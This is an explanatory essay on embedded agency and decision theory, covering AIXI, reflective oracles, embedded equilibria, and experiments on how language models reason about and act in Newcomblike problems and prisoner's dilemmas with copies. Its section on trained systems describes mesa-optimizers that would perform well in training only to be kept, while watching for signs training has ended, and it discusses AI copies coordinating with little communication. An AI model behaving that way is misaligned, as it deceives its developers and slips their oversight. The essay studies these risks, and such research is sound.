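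The strongest results about AIXI concern its predictions. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* compares each program to an expert whom AIXI trusts more whenever the expert predicts better than AIXI does. If AIXI gives an expert an initial weight of 2^(−1,000), AIXI's predictions can never fall more than 1,000 bits behind that expert's in total. Falling one bit behind means having given half as much probability as the expert did to what happened. This bound holds even if none of the experts is right about the world. In the long run, AIXI therefore predicts as well as any program could, whether or not the world is computable.

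Much less is known about AIXI's actions. AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn at random using AIXI's own weights, but this is nearly true by definition. A variant that uses Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. In the long run, this variant does as well as possible in any environment that a program with access to random numbers could produce. Both results assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

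### Why AIXI isn't among its own hypotheses

Realizability is the assumption that the agent's prior gives the true environment some positive probability. When the true environment includes other agents, game theorists call this assumption a grain of truth.

AIXI doesn't satisfy this condition in a world that contains AIXI. Its hypotheses are all programs, but no program can compute AIXI's choices, because some of the programs AIXI considers run forever without producing an answer and there is no general way to tell which ones do. An environment containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses.

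An agent can predict well even if none of its hypotheses is true, but MIRI warns that the agent's estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, that it may misidentify causes, and that its beliefs may never settle. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time or that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60 per cent hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. With ten more heads than tails, the agent is 98 per cent sure of the 60 per cent hypothesis. But a fair coin will eventually produce ten more tails than heads, which will make the agent equally sure of the other hypothesis, and the agent will keep switching between the two forever.

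Including the agent's own actions in its hypotheses isn't enough to solve the problem. In 2025, Cole Wyeth and Hutter studied "joint AIXI", which uses a single weighted average of programs to predict both its actions and its observations. According to Meulemans and colleagues, joint AIXI's behaviour still falls outside its own hypotheses, and it fails to learn certain sequences of actions and observations that no program could produce. Wyeth and Hutter use this result to define a failure of embeddedness precisely.

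### Two agents that model each other

Game theory has a similar problem even with simple agents. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly choose heads or tails. Alice wins a round if their choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. Alice starts out believing that Bob either always plays heads or always plays tails, so her best policy is to copy his previous move. If Bob considers only the same two policies for Alice, both of his hypotheses are false, because she is copying him.

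We could add "copies my previous move" to Bob's list. Once he is confident that Alice is doing this, he will switch sides every round. But "switches every round" is missing from Alice's list, and adding it gives her a new best policy that may be missing from Bob's. Meulemans and colleagues call this circular dependency the core of the problem. A solution needs a list of policies that already includes the best responses of agents who use that list.

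MIRI compares the difficulty to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else, so any definite map will be wrong. Game theorists avoid this problem by allowing random choices. If Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin, neither can gain by doing anything else, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. But a theory that starts from the equilibrium assumes each player already knows how the other will behave, whereas an agent like AIXI is supposed to learn this from experience.

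In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that agents who play a repeated game, see each other's moves and have a grain of truth eventually learn to play approximately a Nash equilibrium. It is hard to find a large set of hypotheses that gives the agents a grain of truth.

### Reflective oracles

To study problems that no program can solve, computer scientists often imagine an oracle, a device that supplies the answers. An ordinary oracle can tell a program whether other programs will ever stop, but not if those programs use the same oracle. Answering questions about those programs takes a stronger oracle, and programs that use the stronger oracle need one stronger still. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this endless hierarchy with reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that use the same oracle.

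Each question to the oracle has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 on input h greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Allowing the oracle to answer randomly when the probability in question is exactly at the threshold prevents a version of the liar paradox. Suppose a machine M queries the oracle on whether M's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let t be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so M outputs 1 with probability 1 − t. If t were below 1/2, M would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes and t would be 1. If t were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no and t would be 0. Only t = 1/2 is consistent, because M then outputs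 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may answer randomly.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used them to give agents like AIXI a grain of truth. These agents' hypotheses are programs that can consult the oracle. An agent that weighs all these hypotheses and uses them to plan can itself be one of these programs, because it can find any probability it needs by halving the possible range with each answer from the oracle. Ten answers narrow the range to about one part in a thousand. An environment containing such an agent is therefore already among the hypotheses, so there is no need to keep adding more, as there was with Alice and Bob.

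Leike and his colleagues also showed that a program can approximate some reflective oracles. Its guesses eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have. The agents remain far from anything we could build. MIRI points out that they need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. Their hypotheses can include the agents themselves only because those hypotheses also have unlimited computing power.

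A real agent has to use a coarse model of the world, made up of things like tables and chairs instead of atoms. It may need several models at different levels of detail, which can contradict each other. MIRI treats this as one open problem among several, while John Wentworth thinks the problems of embedded agency mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. A theory of abstraction might explain how an agent can fit a useful model of a rival into a small memory. It is less clear how it would help with the road map problem, which arises for coarse maps as well as detailed ones.

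### Beliefs about whole universes

AIXI's hypotheses describe how an environment would respond to AIXI's actions, but they don't predict the actions. In the framework that Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, proposed in 2025, each hypothesis is a "universe" that assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent averages over universes to predict its own next action (its self-model) and what it will observe after each possible action (its environment model).

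Such an agent learns from its own behaviour. If one universe assigned the agent's latest action a probability of 0.9 and another assigned it 0.3, the first universe's probability relative to the second's triples. If the two universes also assign different probabilities to other agents' actions, the agent's predictions of those actions change too. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs "coupled". Self-AIXI, an earlier design by Catt and colleagues, also predicts its own actions, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. It therefore learns nothing about other agents from its own actions.

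Suppose an agent is playing the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in program games (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects). It believes the other player is a copy of itself with probability 0.6 and unrelated with probability 0.4. An unrelated player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it defects, that probability is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 for defecting, so the agent cooperates.

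This follows evidential decision theory (EDT), because the agent treats its own action as evidence about the other player. However, a causal decision theory (CDT) agent can hold the same coupled beliefs without updating them on an action it is only considering. If it thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect, it gives the other player a 50 per cent chance of cooperating whichever action it considers. Its expected payoff is then 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it defects.

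Meulemans and colleagues choose EDT because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible and because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions. They leave out functional decision theory (FDT) because it is hard to formalise in a setting with many steps and isn't closely related to those models. Their reasons for choosing EDT are good reasons to study agents that follow it, but a causal decision theorist wouldn't accept that new kinds of cooperation are evidence that cooperating is rational. To argue that it is rational, Meulemans and colleagues also rely on earlier defences of EDT, including Arif Ahmed's examples in which CDT, unlike EDT, leads an agent to choose inconsistently over time.

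The ideal agent in this framework plans over the whole future and ignores its self-model when choosing. A version that needs less computation plans one step ahead and uses the self-model to predict what it will do after that. As the self-model learns to predict these improved choices, the agent in effect plans further ahead. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of planning steps, there is a computable environment, together with a way of measuring simplicity, in which the agent never learns to choose as well as the ideal agent. This disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues. Agents whose planning depth keeps growing avoid this failure.

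### Learning that the other player is a copy

An agent can learn from experience how likely it is to be facing a copy. In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round, so neither has a reason to build a reputation. Each starts with a probability α that the other is a copy, and assumes that if it isn't, the two policies were drawn independently from the same large set.

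With these payoffs, the agent cooperates exactly when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Suppose that both have defected in every round so far, and let m be the probability that a policy drawn at random would have done so. If the players are copies, this history has probability m, because only one policy was drawn. If they are independent, it has probability m². The probability that the other player is a copy is therefore

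α / (α + (1 − α)m)

The table shows what happens with α = 0.2 and some invented values of m.

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

The agents begin by defecting, and each time their actions match, they become more confident that they are copies. Both start cooperating in the fourth round and continue because each further match adds to this confidence.

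The agents don't always become confident enough that they are facing a copy to start cooperating. If a policy drawn at random has a 10 per cent chance of defecting forever against a defector, m never falls below 0.1. With α = 0.05, the probability they assign to facing a copy then never rises above 0.35, so two identical agents defect forever, and what they observe remains consistent with their beliefs.

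### Embedded equilibria

A Nash equilibrium assumes that the other players would keep their policies if one player changed hers. Meulemans and colleagues replace it with two concepts. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, every agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are correlated with others', and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents know each other's policies and agree on which other universes are possible and how likely each one is. They use these shared beliefs to evaluate actions that none of them would take. Cooperation between copies can be an equilibrium of either kind, although it is never a Nash equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played once.

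Their main theorem is about agents that play an infinitely repeated game and see each other's moves. If each agent has a grain of truth and gives every possible history positive probability, then for any margin of error there is a time after which the agents will almost certainly be in a subjective embedded equilibrium to within that margin. If they also share the same prior, their behaviour approaches that of an embedded equilibrium.

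Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to agents that predict themselves, to show that these conditions can hold for a large set of hypotheses. They also introduce an alternative, the "reflective universal inductor", which answers queries about the agent's own predictions. It leaves programs that never finish out of the forecast, whereas a reflective oracle can assign them arbitrary outputs. With the new oracle, however, all the agents must share one prior. They can also consult it only a limited number of times for each action, so they can't plan over an infinite future.

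The theorem is less informative outside simple repeated games, where an agent may also have to learn what rewards its actions bring. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent convinced that leaving its room would mean never receiving reward again will stay inside, so it never sees evidence against this belief. A grain of truth guarantees that the agent will learn to predict what happens when it stays, but it may never learn what would happen if it left. The same is true of agents that don't include themselves in their hypotheses.

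### Why simplicity makes similar agents correlated

An agent's prior largely determines whether its copies cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent whose prior favours short programs, as AIXI's does, will naturally treat similar agents as correlated.

Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe each of two agents. If they have nothing in common, describing both takes about 2,000 bits. If they are the same, we can describe one and add an instruction to run it twice, which might take 1,010 bits in total. The saving is 990 bits, so the prior makes this pair roughly 2^990 times as likely as it would if the agents' policies were independent. More formally, the degree of similarity between a policy π and an environment ν is

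S = log [w(π and ν together) / (w(π) · w(ν))]

where w is the prior probability. It is zero for every pair if the agent's beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a simplicity prior it is not always zero, and that some pairs have a similarity as large as we like. This holds whichever programming language we use to measure simplicity.

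The theorem doesn't imply that two copies will cooperate. In the repeated game, α is the total probability of all universes with two copies, so its size depends on how much probability goes to universes with independent players. If it takes 10 more bits to describe "run one program twice" than "run two programs", α is about one in a thousand. "Always defect" is also a very simple policy. If its prior probability is 1 in 32, m can never fall below that, and the agents need an α above about 0.03 to start cooperating. With these numbers, the copies defect forever. A different programming language could reverse the result. Agents that start with strong evidence of being copies, for example because they know that the same developer deployed both, don't depend on the prior in this way.

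### Actions the agent is sure it won't take

An agent with a good self-model will become nearly certain of what it is about to do. If it gave the alternatives a probability of exactly zero, their expected utility would be undefined, as in the five-and-ten problem. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", meaning the agent must give every possible history a positive probability. An agent meets this condition if its hypotheses include one universe in which everything happens at random.

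That makes every forecast well defined, but not necessarily reasonable. If the agent almost certainly won't take an action, the action's value depends on the unlikely universes in which the agent does take it, just as a cosmic ray could make a good path look terrible.

In the limit where an agent is certain of its action, its forecasts for other actions depend on how it became certain. Suppose two players always cooperate, and one of them became certain of this through beliefs that gave mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε, with ε shrinking towards zero. Under these beliefs, if it defects, the other player certainly defects too, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is better, at 2. If its beliefs had instead given the probability ε to its defecting while the other player cooperated, defecting would be worth 3, and cooperating would no longer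 be its best response. Both sets of beliefs have the same limit, and nothing that happens between the players can distinguish them.

An embedded equilibrium removes the ambiguity because the agents share a list of possible universes and their probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that this list could reflect facts about nature, such as genetic kinship, or a designer's decision to make an agent play against itself. So something outside the agent again determines what would happen if it acted differently, as when a programmer had to decide which parts of the world run the agent's policy.

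### The objections to EDT

In the smoking lesion problem, one lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, with the same risks and payoffs as before. An agent has learned that its planning determines whether it smokes, and that it would make the same choice with or without the lesion. Smoking might then seem to be no evidence of the lesion, as in Ellery Eells's defence of EDT.

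But if the agent predicts that it will refrain, its forecast for smoking comes entirely from unlikely universes in which it smokes for some other reason. If 99 per cent of the smokers in these universes have the lesion, the agent still regards smoking as very bad news and refrains. It would smoke only if universes in which it smokes for reasons unrelated to the lesion outweighed these by about 480 to 1. Eells's defence requires the agent to know what to expect from both actions, but self-knowledge covers only the action it usually takes.

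The termite letter is even harder for these agents. Like any EDT agent, they pay the $1,000, and more experience doesn't help. Because of the predictor's rule for sending the letter, an agent that pays always finds the house clean, and if it ever refused, it would find termites.

So the framework shares EDT's disadvantages as well as its advantages in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Its agents don't distinguish a correlation due to another agent reasoning the same way from one due to a lesion. FDT can, but only if someone supplies its dependency graph.

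### The comparison with foundation models

Meulemans and colleagues present their agents as a "theoretical model organism" for AI systems built on foundation models, which are large networks trained to predict sequences of data. Such a network can predict both the AI's actions and its observations of the world, much as the agent in their theory uses one set of beliefs to predict both. When agents predict each other, the network can predict them without getting stuck in a loop, because it returns a learned forecast instead of simulating each agent's reasoning about the others.

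They expect developers to deploy vast numbers of AI agents, many built on shared models, and suggest that these agents could use their similarity to coordinate with very little communication.

The comparison is closest for a system that uses a network's predictions to plan. Meulemans and colleagues note that developers usually use the predictive network as a starting point instead, then train it by rewarding actions that worked well in the past. This training can change which actions the system takes without making it consult any forecast of its own behaviour. The convergence theorem also requires a grain of truth, which the ideal agents get from an oracle that no computer can run. A trained network has only the patterns it learned from its data, and these may not cover a world with many copies of itself.

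## Whether the models apply to AI systems that are trained

Developers make a large language model by training a network of billions of adjustable numbers to predict text, then adjusting it further by rewarding the outputs they want. They don't write a decision rule into it. The finished network contains no table of outcomes and utilities, and it doesn't search for proofs about its own code. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, but only because FairBot is defined as a program that acts on proofs. Language models aren't defined that way, so a theorem about ideal agents implies nothing about them without an argument connecting the two.

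### Replies from theory

Demski and Garrabrant accept much of this. They don't think anyone will write future AI systems in second-order logic, or that real systems will fail because they are "bad at counterfactuals". They took most of their problems from an earlier MIRI agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, which listed things it would be useful to understand about aligning AI, but they present these problems as parts of one intellectual puzzle about how agency works. They compare their work to science and most alignment research to engineering, because they work forwards from whatever seems most confusing rather than backwards from what a system has to do.

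They still expect a practical benefit. The usual concepts of agency fail when the agent is part of its world, and they think developers who rely on those concepts while building powerful systems would be in a bad position. They also doubt that researchers will clear up the confusion just by trying to make AI more capable.

This reply includes no prediction about today's language models, so evidence about them can hardly refute it. Developers have built far more capable systems since 2019 without solving the puzzles, which suggests that capability doesn't depend on solving them. But Demski and Garrabrant were mainly worried about whether developers would understand what they had built.

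A bolder reply is that capable systems will approach the ideal whatever they are made of, because training penalises waste. This repeats the coherence argument, which at best gives reason to expect some pressure towards maximising expected utility. The argument helps even less in choosing between causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), because an agent that follows any one of them would judge the other two wasteful.

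Training is also a search through an enormous number of possible programs, so theorists can analyse the search even if nobody understands the program it finds. Demski and Garrabrant worry that the search will find a program that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that this goal will differ from the one the developers rewarded. They call such a program a mesa-optimizer. Their example is evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who want many other things. A mesa-optimizer that understood its situation might do well in training only so that the developers would keep it, while looking for signs that training was over.

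A simple model shows how little testing alone can establish. Suppose a program is safe if it prints 1 forever and catastrophic if it ever prints 0. A tester can't read the program but knows its code is L symbols long. Of all the programs of that length that eventually print 0, one takes the longest to do so. She can be certain her program is safe only after it has printed 1 for longer than that. As L grows, this waiting time grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. So does a rough average, found by dividing the waiting time by the number of programs of length L, because that number grows only exponentially.

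A few programs that wait an extraordinarily long time account for that average, so it is a poor guide to a typical program, and training doesn't pick programs at random. But the model applies to neural networks as well as logical agents, since it requires only code that people can run but can't understand.

### What language models say about Newcomblike problems

A language model might also behave like one of the ideal agents without containing anything that resembles that agent's formula. Researchers can test this by asking the model about a dilemma or by putting it in one.

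Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions of the first kind in December 2024. According to the LessWrong post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, they found that models with more general ability or a better understanding of decision theory were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The post also cites an informal survey from June 2025 in which every model took one box. It repeats the exercise with models from early 2026 and finds that they take one box and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which is the combination Yudkowsky and Soares wanted from a decision theory. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to a separate puzzle about probability.)

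People have also defended this combination at length online, in text that developers use for training. A model could repeat it without having any general tendency to reason that way, so unfamiliar questions are more informative. The dataset is now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, most of them original and by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have an objectively correct answer, and random guessing would score 40 per cent on them. The other 130 are about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box, and have no correct answer.

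The best models answer nearly all the questions in the first group correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 98 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. So if such a model chose wrongly in a Newcomblike problem, the cause would probably not be ignorance of the theories.

The attitude questions are harder to interpret. Anthropic ran the dataset on several of its models when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, objects that the questions can't show whether a model favours FDT, and notes that Opus 4.7 says, when asked directly, that it doesn't endorse EDT. Researchers who work on the dataset replied in the comments that EDT and FDT almost always give the same answer to these questions. The trend is therefore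 about equally good evidence of a growing preference for either theory over CDT.

They also looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Setting aside those that also tested something else left 17.

| How the theories answer the question | Number of questions |
| --- | --- |
| EDT, an updateless version of EDT and FDT all agree | 13 |
| Ordinary EDT disagrees with the other two | 2 |
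| Unclear | 1 |
| The question mentions EDT by name, so EDT and FDT differ | 1 |

If Opus 4.7 were simply following FDT, the first row should be empty. One of those 13 questions was a disguised smoking lesion problem. Under both theories the agent would do the equivalent of smoking, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of refraining. So its answers lean away from CDT but don't exactly match any rival theory.

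One of the questions they set aside shows how easily a score can mislead. In it, an AI assistant notices that a program its user has written will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone who rejected CDT could also say no, because the user hadn't asked for advice about decision theory.

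### Whether their answers are consistent

An ideal agent has one set of probabilities and one set of preferences, but a language model answers each question afresh, and two conversations with the same model may produce inconsistent answers. Cooper and colleagues measure this inconsistency with a test called ACCoRD. For example, they ask one instance of a model how likely A is and another how likely it is that A and B are both true. The second probability should never be higher than the first.

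Suppose the model's answers are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for A and B together, and it accepts bets at those odds. A trader buys a ticket from the model for 30 cents that pays $1 if A is true, and sells the model a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if both are true. The trader is sure to gain at least 10 cents, because her ticket pays whenever the model's does. This is the kind of Dutch book that coherence arguments use.

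ACCoRD contains nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, on probabilities and on preferences. A model generated them, and the main results count only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved. Even the highest-scoring models are well below perfect consistency. A model can therefore answer almost all of DTBench's questions about decision theory correctly and still lack the coherent beliefs and preferences that decision theory assumes.

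That doesn't mean a real trader could exploit it. The questions are about abstract topics, the instances don't see each other's answers, and a model managing money might check its earlier bets before making new ones. Scores on the wider index, which gives ACCoRD a weight of 20 per cent, have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues are very uncertain when ACCoRD scores will approach the maximum.

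### What language models do in a prisoner's dilemma

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) put nine language models into a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. At this stage the similarity figures weren't based on any measurement. The researchers sampled each decision ten times. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time.

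| Model | Behaviour as the stated similarity rises |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switch sharply from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Make the same change gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also goes from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, then drops back to zero |
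| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| GPT-4o | Chooses almost at random, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent similarity. Several of the nine models are small or cheap, so a company's strongest system might behave differently.

A change like this could mean that the models treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's, as EDT recommends, or that they are more generous towards players like themselves. To find out which, Kundu and colleagues had another model look for 17 possible justifications in the reasoning that the players wrote before choosing. Getting the most for oneself was an important justification for every model in every setting. As similarity rose, the models more often argued that players who reason alike should choose whatever is best if they all choose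 it, and this argument appeared in up to 96 per cent of cases. Concern for the players' total welfare was mostly absent. This suggests EDT rather than generosity, although written reasoning may not reflect what determined a model's choice. GPT 5.4 mini, however, often reasoned as CDT does, treating the other player's choice as something it couldn't affect.

Many models took the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and then had to assume what the other player would do otherwise. We can see how much this assumption matters with the payoffs used earlier for program games. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Let x be the similarity score.

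- If a player who isn't matching the model's choice simply defects, cooperating is worth 2x and defecting is worth 1. The model should cooperate when x is above 50 per cent.
- If that player does the opposite of what the model does, cooperating is still worth 2x, but defecting is worth x + 3(1 − x) = 3 − 2x. The model should cooperate only when x is above 75 per cent.

Most models made the first assumption, and a few made the second. Two models that both followed EDT could therefore act differently on the same score.

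Kundu and colleagues turn this way of thinking into a new kind of equilibrium. Suppose everybody plays a strategy s and one player considers switching to s′. She assumes that each of the others will switch with her with probability b. For two players, s is a "similarity equilibrium" if no switch would pay:

u(s, s) ≥ b · u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) · u(s′, s)

The first term in each bracket is her own strategy and the second is the other player's. With b = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium. With b = 1 the players must choose the strategy that is best if they all choose it. With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium whenever b is at least one half.

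They also prove how much similar players can lose by being less than identical. If R is the difference between a player's best and worst possible payoffs and there are n players, she gets at least as much as in the best outcome where everyone acts alike, minus

R · (1 − b^(n−1))

With b = 0.95, two players lose at most 5 per cent of R, but ten players could lose up to 37 per cent, because 0.95^9 is about 0.63. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as the group grows. Similarity also did much less to produce cooperation in the experiments when there were more than two players.

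The formal theory describes the models' arithmetic fairly well, and the models followed the theory more closely when they could reason at greater length. It describes their use of evidence much less well. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When Kundu and colleagues calculated scores from the players' answers to existing tests, such as moral dilemmas or science questions, the choice of test made little or no difference. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated significantly less when the researchers described the same measure as a difference instead of a similarity.

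An ideal EDT agent would care a great deal about how a similarity score was measured. Two systems might agree on 95 per cent of science questions and still make unrelated choices in a prisoner's dilemma, in which case the score gives neither a reason to cooperate. A developer could exploit a model that ignored this by training a defector to give ordinary answers to science questions.

When Kundu and colleagues let models read another model's answers and reasoning and judge how similar it was to themselves, the models consistently rated it as highly similar. These ratings produced cooperation more reliably than scores from fixed measures did. That reliability may rest partly on a mistake, since the other players could be quite different from the models judging them. Other researchers, whom Kundu and colleagues cite, told models only whether the other player would reach the same conclusion.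 In that experiment, cooperation depended on whether a model expected to share the other player's reasoning, not on whether they were the same model.

### How training can change a model's decision theory

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, an experiment from August 2026, found that training a model against copies of itself, with a natural way of scoring the training, made it less likely to cooperate with those copies, though we might expect it to learn to cooperate.

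The experimenters gave Kimi K2.6 a series of prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of itself with the same prompt. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 attempts and graded each one by how much it would earn on average against the other 15. They then reinforced attempts that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it.

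Suppose 12 of the 16 attempts cooperate.

| Attempt | The other 15 attempts | Grade | Difference from the average of 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates | 11 cooperate, 4 defect | (11 − 4) / 15 = 0.47 | −0.28 |
| Defects | 12 cooperate, 3 defect | (12 × 2) / 15 = 1.60 | +0.85 |

Training therefore makes defection more common. From any starting mix that contains both actions, this continues until every attempt defects and earns 0. If all had cooperated, each would have earned 1.

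This happens because the grading holds the other attempts fixed and rewards whichever action does better against them, which is how a CDT agent evaluates an action. Demski and Garrabrant's security guard similarly learned to steal because its occasional random thefts didn't change how the interviewer treated it. If the experimenters had instead scored each attempt against a duplicate that always made the same choice, cooperators would have earned 1 and defectors 0, and training would have favoured cooperation.

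The training also changed Kimi's answers about decision theory in general. Across 1,000 samples, it became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Kimi had never strongly favoured EDT. When its open-ended answers rejected CDT, they mostly favoured FDT or updateless decision theory (UDT). The experimenters also tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison, and each favoured FDT in all 100 samples.

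Kimi's answers after training depended on the wording of the question. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered no in all 20 samples, both before and after training. LessWrong users mostly recommend cooperating, so its answers after training conflict. Mentioning the site seems to have brought up arguments that Kimi would otherwise have rejected.

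Kimi K2.6 was also among the models that Kundu and colleagues tested, so its stated views can be roughly compared with its actions. Before the extra training, it favoured theories that recommend cooperating with a copy, and it cooperated when told that the other player was very similar. After the training, its stated views and its actions in the training environment both moved towards CDT. The two therefore seem to be related, at least in this case.

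The experimenters designed the environment to show the effect with as few resources as possible, and they think it very unlikely that a company would train a commercial model on anything so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. In more varied training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker, although the total amount of training could be far larger. Companies might also be able to undo the effect by training for the views they want.

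Even so, the result is a good answer to the claim that the formal theories have nothing to do with trained systems. Kimi doesn't contain the CDT formula, but the direction training would push it could be predicted from whether other choices are held fixed or vary with one's own. This use of decision theory needs only a description of how developers calculate the reward, which they know exactly.

### Where the work continues

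Much of the recent research measures and trains existing models instead of designing ideal ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, produces DTBench and the other conceptual reasoning tests with Anthropic. Kundu and colleagues come from the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship and Carnegie Mellon University, where Conitzer's laboratory continues the work on games between AI systems.

Some researchers still build new kinds of agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that neither CDT nor EDT agents accurately represent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. Infra-Bayesian agents use sets of probability distributions and plan for the worst one, so they don't need to assume that any single hypothesis is exactly true.

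The groups give different reasons for their work. One researcher on the DTBench team wrote in the discussion of Opus 4.7 that she sees the point of her career as making decision theory go well in AI systems. Cooper and colleagues also hope that AI systems will soon do some of this research themselves. Many questions about reducing the risks of advanced AI can't be settled by experiment or proof, but current training works best where developers can check the answers.

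The test that makes up 60 per cent of their index therefore measures how well a model judges arguments. It contains 560 short texts that each defend a position, on subjects including decision theory and AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against them. Human researchers rated how good the arguments were, and a model scores well if its ratings match theirs. Random guessing scores 0 on the combined index, and the best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91, because human ratings are noisy.

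A model that matched these ratings perfectly would still repeat any mistakes the raters made. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments herself, although agreement was high when several people rated the same one. For decision theory, where experts have disagreed since 1969, a high score shows that a model can follow the debate about as well as the raters can.

The DTBench researchers tentatively plan to add more questions on which updateless theories and ordinary EDT imply different answers, to measure the two differences separately. They don't expect to do the same for FDT and updateless EDT, because it is hard to find a case where everyone agrees that those two theories imply different choices.
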